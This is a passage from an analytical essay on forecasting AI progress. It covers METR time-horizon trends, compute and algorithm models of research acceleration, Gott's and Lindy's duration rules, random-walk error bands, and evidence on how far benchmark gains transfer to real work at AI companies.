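To check the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of open-weight models. Within each family, the versions differ in training compute but hardly at all in algorithms. A single slope on logarithmic axes explained 91% of the remaining variation in time horizon, and 95% after a correction for models with too little training data for their size. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute multiplied the time horizon by 2.8. This slope is close to the exponent of 0.52 that METR's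 original seven-month trend requires. But the largest models fell somewhat below the line, and most of the time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's 2025 projections of its spending, which keep computing power close to its past trend until about 2028 and then let it slow. They forecast a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone is delayed by seven years, because the 80% time horizon trails the 50% one and more of its growth falls in the slow period. When they allowed for the bend they had seen in the largest models, even a one-week time horizon was delayed by seven years.

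These dates are now obsolete. GPT-6 Astra reached a time horizon of about a working week in September 2026. Reaching one working month takes two more doublings, which would last until spring 2027 at METR's latest pace and until the end of 2027 at the old seven-month pace. Both dates come before the projected slowdown. The slowdown may still delay later milestones. Suppose the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months until January 2028, when it reaches about 870 hours, and every 7.2 months after that. It would then reach one working year about four months later than it would have without the slowdown, and each further doubling would add another 3.6 months of delay.

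### One-off gains that look like a trend

Some gains come from giving one kind of work a larger share of computing power, and they can follow a steady trend for years before running out, because a share cannot exceed 100%. A developer whose total computing power grows fourfold a year might give 1% of it to reinforcement learning in the first year, 4% in the second, 16% in the third and 64% in the fourth. Its computing power for reinforcement learning would grow 16-fold a year until then, but little more than fourfold a year afterwards. Since 16 is 4 squared, the exponential growth rate would halve. If this kind of training drove the time horizon, a four-month doubling time would become eight months, even with no change in the growth of the chip supply. dprkay thinks the real share is already very high and may be impossible to double again.

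Other one-off gains appear as a sudden jump. A company may train a model much larger than its previous ones, or adopt a new method that improves every later model by the same amount. New results then run parallel to the old trend line at a fixed distance above it, whereas the distance would keep growing if the slope had increased.

Epoch AI looked for both effects in its April 2026 study of four measures of capability. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series, tested how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. On the three measures that showed an acceleration, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models had jumped upward and were also improving two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual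 measures, so the test is stronger evidence that progress accelerated than it is for any particular rate.

It takes time to tell a one-time jump in an index from a lasting change in its slope. The table shows how far an index that used to gain 15 points a year would rise above its old trend in three hypothetical cases.

| Time since the change | Slope doubles | Jump of 5 points, slope 1.63 times as steep | Jump of 10 points, same slope |
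|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.8 | 7.4 | 10 |
| 6 months | 7.5 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 1 year | 15 | 14.5 | 10 |
| 2 years | 30 | 24 | 10 |

After a year, a doubled slope and a mixture of jump and slope lead to scores half a point apart. Scores from the earlier months could distinguish them, but a company releases only a few models in that time and each score is noisy.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

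The clearest public evidence of a recent acceleration comes from METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited the study, but that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the study for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

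For well-specified tasks, METR estimates a pace about twice the earlier one, with 1.3 to 3 times also plausible. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous about this estimate.

The main public measurement of a speed-up is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions, for instance about how task difficulty varies, gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. An unusually slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later growth look faster.

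The ratio fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Readers cannot check this judgment because Anthropic redacted evidence, including measures of algorithmic progress. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

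### A jump, a late start or a lasting change?

The rival reading centres on Claude Mythos Preview, the first model of a family larger than Anthropic's Opus models. By Anthropic's figures, it scored 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend, while Opus 4.7, released later, scored only about 1 point above that trend. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could therefore argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued as before.

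METR's answer is based on newer models that Anthropic had not released. Their scores were too high to be explained by a single jump, and Brinsa reports that they made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible. Including these models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz.

dprkay accepts that this rules out a jump alone, but shows that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits METR's points quite well. If the steeper slope begins ten weeks after Anthropic's staff first had the model, to allow time for it to affect their research, the factor is 1.69. dprkay's own guess is that progress is now about twice as fast, but that for much of 2026 it was closer to 1.5 times.

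The two readings lead to more similar forecasts than the dispute suggests. The recent trend in METR's graph rises about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before the acceleration. A slope 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one would rise about 25 points a year. Both readings include a large acceleration, and they differ mostly in how much of the past year's gain will recur.

The cause of the recent speed-up is also disputed. In a comment on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that OpenAI's models roughly doubled their rate of improvement in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, while Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Nobody credited OpenAI's speed-up to AI agents, which were too weak at the time. Anthropic's may have happened because the company got large-scale reasoning training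 to work a year later.

This explanation fits the lower ratio of 1.4 for all developers, because OpenAI's earlier speed-up is already part of the historical rate. It fits less well with METR's view that AI caused most of the acceleration, but the reasons for that view are redacted. If late adoption is the cause, Anthropic's index should stay on its new straight line and OpenAI's should show no second break, whereas if AI-assisted research is the cause, both lines should keep getting steeper as the models improve.

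### How AI research could speed itself up

An AI system that helps researchers find better algorithms leads to a stronger system, which helps them more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI would have to help researchers to double progress. Cotra took no part in METR's study and did not see the redacted evidence.

If training compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double the growth rate of effective compute. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra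 settles on a roughly tenfold increase in labour.

Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff, in informal Slack polls, estimated their own speed-up from AI at about twelvefold. This agrees with Cotra's figure, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and people may count tasks they would not have bothered to do without AI.

Whether the feedback can sustain itself depends on how quickly research labour grows as algorithms improve. Adding labour *L* to the model of Whitfill and colleagues gives a growth rate for algorithms of

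(dA/dt)/A ∝ A^(−β) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ,

where α is the weight of labour relative to experiments. Suppose AI supplies the labour, so that *L* is proportional to A^s. With experimental compute held fixed, the growth rate is then proportional to A^(αλs − β). It rises over time if *s* is greater than β/(αλ), and otherwise it declines. Whitfill and colleagues cite estimates for OpenAI of 0.67 for α and 0.95 for λ/β, which put the threshold at about 1.6. Every doubling of the gain from algorithms would have to triple the amount of research labour. If labour and experiments mattered equally, it would have to increase more than fourfold. Below the threshold, AI can still make research much faster, but continued growth requires more chips.

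### The case for bottlenecks

The main version of Whitfill and colleagues' model is even stricter, because it gives labour no effect. If researchers always have more ideas than computing power to test them, extra labour only adds to the ideas waiting to be tested. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try far more. Suppose an experiment took two days to set up and four to run. If AI eliminated the setup time, each experiment would still take four days, and research would go only 1.5 times as fast. A company could get more done by running several experiments at once, but only if it had spare chips.

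If METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration, the strict version is wrong, at least for Anthropic in 2026. METR is also confident that growth in training compute did not speed up, which is further evidence against the strict version, but weaker evidence than it seems. Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute. If Anthropic divides its compute similarly, faster growth in compute for experiments could have contributed to the acceleration without appearing in the training figures.

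Choosing experiments could also become a bottleneck, because running them quickly helps little if none of them is a good idea. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, so outsiders cannot tell how METR weighed experiments against labour. Most of the limits on computing power that have been given dates fall in 2027 and 2028, which may be too late to slow an acceleration already under way.

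## What should be assumed about a trend nobody can explain?

Nobody can tell from the known limits on money, chips and power when AI progress will stop, and no theory explains why the time horizon has grown as fast as it has. A forecaster still has to assume something about how long the growth will last. The simplest default uses only the trend's age, with a median estimate that the trend will last about as long again as it already has.

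The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published this rule in *Nature*, in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). He applied it to our species and estimated, with 95% confidence, a total lifespan of 0.2 to 8 million years. A similar idea is called Lindy's law, which Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, traces to an anecdote about predicting comedians' careers from their past exposure.

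### Deriving the rule

Gott assumes that the observer has not arrived at a special moment. The share of the trend's total life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the trend is *T* years old and ends exactly *t* years from now, that share is T/(T + t). It ends sooner if the share is larger, so

P(end within *t* years) = 1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t).

Setting *t* equal to *T* gives 50%. The 95% range for the remaining life runs from *T*/39 to 39*T*.

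Ord reaches the same formula by another route. Suppose a trend has a constant risk *k* of ending each year, where *k* is unknown and equally likely to be any value from zero to some maximum. For a given *k*, the chance of surviving to age *t* is e^(−kt). Averaging over all the possible values of *k* makes that chance roughly proportional to 1/*t*. A trend that has reached age *T* therefore has a chance of T/(T + t) of lasting another *t* years. In this model, each year the trend survives makes the higher values of *k* less likely, but the actual risk stays the same.

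### Seven years and a 22% chance

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, applied the rule to AI in May 2026. He dated the current era of progress from 2019, which made the trend seven years old. The rule then gives a 2/(7 + 2), or 22%, chance that the trend ends within two more years, and a median end date of 2033. He meant these figures for someone who treats AI progress as a complete mystery.

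Other starting dates are just as defensible.

| Starting point | Age in May 2026 | Chance of an end within two years | Median end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, when a deep neural network first won the ImageNet image-recognition contest | 14 years | 13% | 2040 |
| 2018, OpenAI's first GPT model | 8 years | 20% | 2034 |
| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 years | 22% | 2033 |
| Start of 2023, METR's faster trend | 3.4 years | 37% | 2029 |
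| April 2024, the bend in the capability index | 2.1 years | 49% | 2028 |
| October 2025, the latest reported acceleration | 0.6 years | 77% | End of 2026 |

Alexander describes the rule as a forecast of when a trend will change shape, counted from its last change, which favours the lower rows. In those rows, a trend "ends" when the current pace changes, even if it speeds up, so the 77% is not the chance that AI stalls. AI has been improving at some pace for longer than it has at the current pace, so a forecaster has to decide which trend's end to forecast before choosing an age.

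### What the rule leaves out

The physicist Carlton Caves thinks Gott's derivation proves much less than it seems to. According to Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, the assumption of a random moment shows only that half of all the things now in progress are in the first half of their lives. It does not follow that a particular thing, once its age is known, has an even chance of doubling that age. This depends on how long things of its kind usually last:

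P(survive another *t* years) = S(T + t)/S(T),

where S(T) is the share that reaches age *T*. The formula agrees with Gott's only if S(T) is proportional to 1/*T*, which means that things of this kind have no typical lifespan.

Caves made the point with a bet in 1999, listing 24 dogs that belonged to people in the same physics department and picking out the six that were over ten years old. For each of the six, Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 at two-to-one odds that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott's rule gave every dog an even chance of living that long, so by that rule the bets strongly favored Gott, but Gott declined. Caves would have won all six. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, replied that the rule works for a random dog on the list, not for the oldest ones, which are special by definition.

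This reply is a problem for anyone applying the rule to AI, because forecasters picked the AI trend for having already lasted years and looking straight, rather than at random. Suppose 1,000 trends each have a 20% chance of ending every year. About 210 will still be going after seven years, and each of these has a 36% chance of ending within the next two, while the rule gives 22%. The rule's figure is too low because it counts survival as evidence of low risk, when these trends survived by luck. If the yearly risk were 5%, the true figure would be 10% and the rule would be too pessimistic, but nobody knows the yearly risk for AI.

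Gott also refuses to apply the rule at weddings, because the guests have come to see a marriage begin. The same problem affects the last row of the table, the pace since October 2025. People are looking at that pace because it is new, so its short duration so far is poor evidence that it will end soon.

Gott tested the rule on the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway shows that were open on 27 May 1993, and on the 313 heads of state and government in power that day. The 95% range was right for 295 of the first 312 leaders whose cases were decided. Ord reports that it was right for all 42 shows that had closed by 2016. But the top of this range is about 1,500 times the bottom, so these successes provide little evidence about the median, which is the part of the rule that matters for AI.

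One of Gott's own examples shows that a forecaster who knows more can do much better. On that day in 1993, Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days.

| Evidence used | 95% range for the remaining time in office |
|---|---|
| Time in office so far | 3 to 4,953 days |
| Terms of earlier presidents | 72 to 4,295 days |
| Earlier presidents and the constitution's rules | 226 to 2,796 days |

Clinton left office 2,795 days later, so all three ranges were right, the last by one day. Gott accepts that such data make forecasts more accurate, and recommends using the rule alone when there are none. Between these extremes, Caves's earlier paper, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, suggests a yearly risk that declines with age, as in Gott's rule, but also depends on any time scale the forecaster knows about. For AI, the obvious time scales are how long it will take for chips, power and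 money to become scarce.

Alexander agrees that the best forecast comes from understanding the process, but puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that AI will never reach some worrying level. If they have a model of the inputs, they should be able to explain where existing models of data centres and algorithms go wrong. If they don't, Alexander asks why they shouldn't default to Lindy's law. This is a good answer to people who only point out that every exponential ends, and to curve-fitting without a model of the inputs, such as the logistic fit to METR's data that newer AI models soon overtook. But anyone who confidently forecasts that growth will continue until 2036 also needs a model, because Lindy's law gives a seven-year-old trend only a 41% chance of lasting another ten years.

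### Technologies as random walks

Gott's rule doesn't estimate how far a trend will have gone by a certain date. Farmer and Lafond (2015) studied this in *How predictable is technological progress?* by measuring how far past technologies strayed from simple extrapolations. They collected cost data for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to polystyrene and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount.

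They modelled each technology as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ.

Here *y* is the logarithm of the cost, μ is its average yearly change, and *n* is a random shock with a standard deviation of *K*. In a random walk, the loss from a bad year is permanent, and the next forecast starts from the new level. Forecasters who fit a straight line to the logarithms treat a bad year as a temporary departure from that line.

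Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting, which means forecasting past data from still earlier data. They placed themselves in each past year in turn, estimated μ and *K* from the latest five yearly changes, and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with what happened. For a forecast τ years ahead from a record of *m* yearly changes, the model predicts an average squared error of

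K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The first τ comes from new shocks, which accumulate. The term τ²/*m* comes from the error in the estimated growth rate, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes and less the longer the record is. The two terms are equal when the forecast goes as far ahead as the record goes back. The fraction (m − 1)/(m − 3) allows for the difficulty of estimating *K* from a few years of data.

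The errors grew much as the formula predicts as forecasts reached further ahead, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Shocks in neighbouring years tend to go in the same direction, and Farmer and Lafond added a correction for this that fitted the data well. Longer records gave better forecasts, at least up to the 16 years they tested. They found no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, and some evidence of over-optimism beyond that.

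These results are probably too favourable, because Farmer and Lafond decided which technologies were improving from their whole records, including the years they then forecast. They left out 13 technologies, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to exclude.

Knowing a likely cause of progress may not improve the forecast much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on the date with forecasts based on cumulative production, as in Wright's law. The forecasts based on production were only slightly more accurate, and when one method made a large error, the other usually erred in the same direction.

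### An error band for the time horizon

The same method gives a very wide band for AI. The longest time horizon that METR has estimated was 2 seconds for models released by the end of 2019, 9 seconds in 2020 and 2021, 36 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 38 minutes in 2024, 6 hours 34 minutes in 2025 and about 40 hours in 2026. Over these seven yearly changes, the horizon grew by an average factor of 4.9 a year, doubling every 5.2 months. In natural logarithms *K* is 0.79, so growth in a single year typically differs from the average by a factor of about 2.2.

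The table starts from 40 hours in late 2026 and includes Farmer and Lafond's correction for related shocks.

| Date | Median | 50% range | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2027 | 200 hours | 110 to 360 | 60 to 660 |
| Late 2028 | 980 hours | 330 to 2,900 | 110 to 8,500 |
| Late 2029 | 4,800 hours | 1,100 to 21,000 | 260 to 91,000 |

The 80% range for 2029 runs from about six working weeks to 45 working years. Each end is a factor of 19 from the median, or just over four doublings. That is 22 months of growth at the average pace, so the range is less extreme in terms of dates. Much of the width comes from the short record. With 37 yearly changes and the same *K*, the factor would be 10 instead of 19.

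Both of METR's best-known doubling times give forecasts inside the band, so a forecaster using this method could not reject either. After three years, doubling every seven months would give about 1,400 hours, and doubling every 3.6 months would give about 41,000. The forecaster should not also subtract Gott's 22%, because some of the 53 technologies did change pace and the errors already include those breaks.

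Several features of METR's data fit the model badly. More than two-thirds of the variance comes from 2021, for which METR lists no new record. METR has also changed its tasks twice. Some of the variation is measurement error, which doesn't accumulate as real shocks do. The time horizon has also grown about twice as fast as DNA sequencing improved, and that was the fastest-improving technology in Farmer and Lafond's sample, so their tests don't cover a trend this fast.

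Even so, the band is a reason to be wary of narrower ones. In October 2025 Ho and colleagues extended their capability index by three years and converted the result to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The top of that interval is less than 12 times the bottom. In the table, the top of the range for two years ahead is more than 70 times the bottom, even though it is only an 80% range and looks ahead one year less. Ho and colleagues called their forecast naive and warned that it ignores what drives the trend, which could change.

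### Four trends that lasted or stopped

The next table shows how these defaults would have done in the past. It applies Gott's rule to four trends, each at a moment when someone might have asked whether it would continue.

| Trend | Age | Chance of an end within ten years | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, 1965 | 6 years | 63% | Growth continued for decades |
| Solar energy, 2013 | 30 years | 25% | Growth continued, somewhat more slowly |
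| Airspeed record, 1965 | 59 years | 14% | Growth almost stopped |
| Processor clock speed, 2004 | 33 years | 23% | Growth almost stopped |

The youngest trend lasted, and the only two that stopped were those with the lowest chances of ending under the rule. These four cases cannot refute the rule because they were chosen for their outcomes, but they allow a comparison between a trend's age and the other information an observer could have had.

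In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, expected the number of transistors on a chip to keep doubling every year for at least ten years. In 1975 he revised this to every two years. Engineers repeatedly expected printing chips with light to reach its limit, at first when features shrank to about a micrometre. Yet transistor counts rose from 2,300 in Intel's first microprocessor in 1971 to 134 billion in Apple's M2 Ultra in 2023, doubling about every two years. An observer in 1965 could have worked out that transistors were still many thousands of atoms wide, so physics allowed them to shrink much further, but nobody could have named the inventions that would make this possible. The original pace lasted only about ten more years, so even in this case, whether the trend ended depends on whether a slowdown counts as an end.

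Solar energy grew by 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013. Farmer and Lafond extended this trend and found that solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They contrasted this with an optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency, in which solar panels supplied 16% of *electricity* in 2050, a figure the agency had recently raised from 11%. By 2024 solar already supplied about 7% of electricity. This is roughly 3% of all energy, while the exponential would have reached about 6%. After a decade, solar was about two years behind the extrapolation, but the agency's scenario now seems likely to be much further off. An observer in 2013 could have known that solar supplied only about 0.2% of the world's energy, so demand was far from limiting its growth, and that the price of panels had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980.

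The official airspeed record rose from 41 km/h in 1906 to 3,331 km/h in 1965, but the last increase, in 1976, took it only to 3,530 km/h. Alexander argues that an engineer could have calculated the engines' limit, and an economist could have seen that no country had a reason to pay for the next kind of engine. The economic limit mattered more, because much higher speeds were possible for anyone willing to pay. The rocket-powered X-15, which doesn't count towards this record, flew at more than 7,200 km/h in 1967.

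Processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip performs per second, rose from 0.74 million in Intel's first microprocessor to 3.8 billion in its Pentium 4 in 2004. Twenty more years at that pace would have given over 600 billion, but the fastest desktop chips now reach about 6 billion. Heat caused the slowdown, which engineers had foreseen. In 2001 Intel's Pat Gelsinger warned that chips would soon produce as much heat per unit of area as a nuclear reactor if designers carried on in the same way.

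In all four cases, the number of doublings left before the nearest limit would have been a better guide than the trend's age. But the right limit is easier to identify in hindsight, and experts can misjudge the technology they know best. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three.

A limit on one input also need not stop the larger trend. When clock speeds stalled, manufacturers put several processors on each chip, and total computing power kept growing. By contrast, aircraft makers had faster engines but no customers for them. If limits on spending and electricity slow the growth of AI's computing power, progress will depend on whether better algorithms can compensate, as extra processors did.

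## Do benchmark gains carry over to real work?

METR's time horizons and Epoch's index both measure performance on tasks prepared for testing. Even an accurate score can mislead a forecaster, because ordinary jobs are harder for AI in ways that tests leave out. The transfer gap is the difference between the performance a benchmark score suggests and a system's performance in real work. A gap of constant size moves the forecast date back by a fixed amount of time, but the delay keeps growing if performance on real work also improves more slowly than test scores.

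### What benchmark tasks leave out

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with results that a program can check. As METR points out, most jobs don't consist of such tasks. They involve dealing with other people, and no program can score the outcome. An employee also knows things that a task description wouldn't include, such as what the team agreed last month or why a strange piece of code exists.

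METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who knows the project. On a small number of issues in METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor ten hours might therefore take a maintainer between about half an hour and two hours.

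Kwa and colleagues also rated tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as whether the situation changes during the work and whether a mistake can be undone. AI agents did worse on messier tasks, even after allowing for length, but their success rose at a similar pace on messier and cleaner ones. This is some evidence that the gap stays constant, but only over a narrow range of messiness. The average task had about three of the 16 signs, and none came close to the 9 to 15 they estimated for writing a good research paper.

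When METR applied its method outside software, it found similar exponential trends, but time horizons differed widely between fields. Those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

### Code that passes its tests

Most programming benchmarks count a solution as correct if it passes a set of tests, but software maintainers require more before they accept a change. METR's *Research Update* (2025) measured the difference on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, passed the original developers' tests in 38% of its attempts.

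METR (2025) then picked one attempt per task at random and judged by hand whether the project could accept the code without meaningful extra work. None of the code met that standard. Some of it did not do its main job, and much of the rest lacked adequate tests or documentation, or broke the project's rules on formatting and quality. METR estimated that code which passed the original tests still needed 20 to 30 minutes of repair, about a third of the time an experienced developer would have needed for the whole task.

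The drop from 38% to zero makes the gap look larger than it is, because code that needs 25 minutes of repair can still save most of an hour. With only 18 attempts, zero acceptable results is also compatible with a true rate of about 15%. METR had spent only a few hours improving the agent's instructions, and a developer could train a model to write tests and follow formatting rules. The study is good evidence that automatic scoring overstates usefulness, but weak evidence of how large the difference is for models of late 2026.

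### Do developers finish sooner?

Timing people at their normal work measures usefulness more directly. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, METR asked 16 developers to list tasks they needed to do on projects they knew well, then randomly assigned each of the 246 tasks to be done with or without access to AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to shorten the work by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had shortened it by 20%.

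Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models they used, had a 50% time horizon of about an hour. The trial doesn't contradict that figure, because these developers had years of experience with their projects, so they needed less help than a contractor would, and they held the results to their projects' standards. Their mistaken impression of their own speed-up is a reason to discount other people's reports of theirs, including the twelvefold figure from Anthropic's staff polls.

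METR repeated the trial with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now finished 18% sooner with AI (interval from 38% sooner to 9% later), and newly recruited developers finished 4% sooner (interval from 15% sooner to 9% later). According to METR (2026), two changes in how developers worked had undermined the design. Many left out tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so leaving them out would make the measured benefit too small. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

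A newer design avoids the first problem by giving everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to make a model-training script run faster, using one of two randomly assigned models. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight hours with Claude Opus 4.6, so they were 1.8 times as fast. This is a large gain for models released about four months apart, but it comes from a pilot with one task, and a script's running time can be measured exactly. The result shows that people benefit from a better model on clean work, but a separate trial is needed for messy work.

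### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues tested models on two kinds of work that no program can score: designing evaluations and judging philosophical arguments. METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful, and the models were worse than people at judging the arguments. Designing evaluations is a realistic part of AI research, since someone has to decide what is worth measuring.

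Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Evidently a design can reach the bar and still be of no use to METR's staff. We also can't calculate a doubling time from two verbal grades a year apart, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

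OpenAI's researchers describe a similar weakness. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises interviews in which they criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They credited a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas.

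### How often OpenAI's agents finish a task

The largest published body of evidence on real work comes from inside OpenAI. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete, without further help, the research tasks that OpenAI's staff give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

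AI agents' success depends heavily on the type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks on inference (running a finished model).

These differences make the trend harder to interpret, because the mix of tasks also changed between March and October. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of one type of task and 25% of another, and these rates stay constant. If the easier type grows from a fifth of all tasks to half, overall success rises from 36% to 52% although the agents have not improved. A changing mix could also hide some real improvement, because researchers may trust better agents with harder tasks of the same length.

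METR's formula converts OpenAI's figures into rough time horizons. This calculation uses 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the two ranges, as typical task lengths. The drop in the log odds of success when task length doubles, β, was about 0.46 in October (from −0.16 to −0.62) and about 0.69 in March. Extending the two curves to 50% and 80% success gives the following estimates.

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
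|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% estimate for October is close to the data. The 80% estimates are much less certain, because they assume that the curve continues unchanged down to tasks as short as 15 minutes, and none of OpenAI's four success rates is above 46%. One row also implies that agents are improving almost as fast on real work as on benchmarks, while the other implies that they have hardly improved.

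Agents with an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes can still be useful for longer work. Suppose a task takes a researcher 170 minutes, and an agent succeeds 46% of the time. If it takes 20 minutes to brief the agent and check the result, and the researcher does the whole task after a failure, the average time falls to 112 minutes. Delegation saves time as long as briefing and checking take less than 78 minutes. This may be why OpenAI's staff value agents that fail more than half the time. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

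### Naam's factor of 33

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasters have badly overestimated what AI can do. The essay compares two estimates of the 80% time horizon. One comes from the companies' records of real tasks, and the other from a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, converted using the statistical relationship between scores and time horizons. For the same model, the benchmark-based estimate is 33 times the estimate from real tasks at OpenAI and 41 times at Google.

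Naam gets much larger ratios by comparing the companies' figures with the best model available anywhere on 1 September 2026. The index implies a time horizon of 26.7 hours for that model, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Dividing by these ratios gives internal 80% time horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is not far from the 16 minutes in the table above.

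METR's own tests support the smaller ratio. If the 12-minute figure also applies to the comparison between matched models, a ratio of 33 implies a benchmark time horizon of 6.6 hours, close to the 7 hours inferred for GPT-6 Astra. A time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% would mean one of almost 150 hours at 50%, for a model released before Astra. The ratios of 133 and 177 are therefore probably too high by a factor of about four.

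This bears on one objection Naam lists, that the index may not be the ideal measure. The benchmark side of these ratios comes from converting the index to hours, not from running METR's tasks, and the conversion may be out of date. Naam also compares the companies' figures with the original *AI 2027* scenario and finds ratios of 111 and 114, so the case does not rest on the index alone. But that scenario was a forecast, so part of the difference may be forecast error rather than a transfer gap.

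Another objection is that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. A researcher may ask for something that the available data cannot provide, or for a fix to a fault that lies elsewhere. METR's tasks rarely have this problem, because people have completed most of them. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, agents would have completed 54% of the possible two-to-four-hour tasks in October instead of 46%, and 41% of the longer ones instead of 35%. The same calculation as before then gives an 80% time horizon of 34 minutes, twice the earlier figure. If more than 20% were impossible, no agent could reach 80% on tasks of any length. The 50% time horizon is less sensitive to impossible tasks. The gap is also smaller at 50%, where Astra's 40 hours is about 18 times the 2.2 hours in the table.

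The two sides also count different people's hours. METR times contractors who have never seen the project, whereas OpenAI's task lengths refer to its own researchers. If METR's factor of 5 to 18 between contractors and maintainers applied at OpenAI, it would explain most of Naam's factor of 33 and leave a factor of about 2 to 7. This is only a rough estimate, because METR's factor comes from a handful of issues. The gap would still be real, because a company that wants to replace its researchers' work has to measure that work in their hours. But this mismatch should stay about the same size as models improve.

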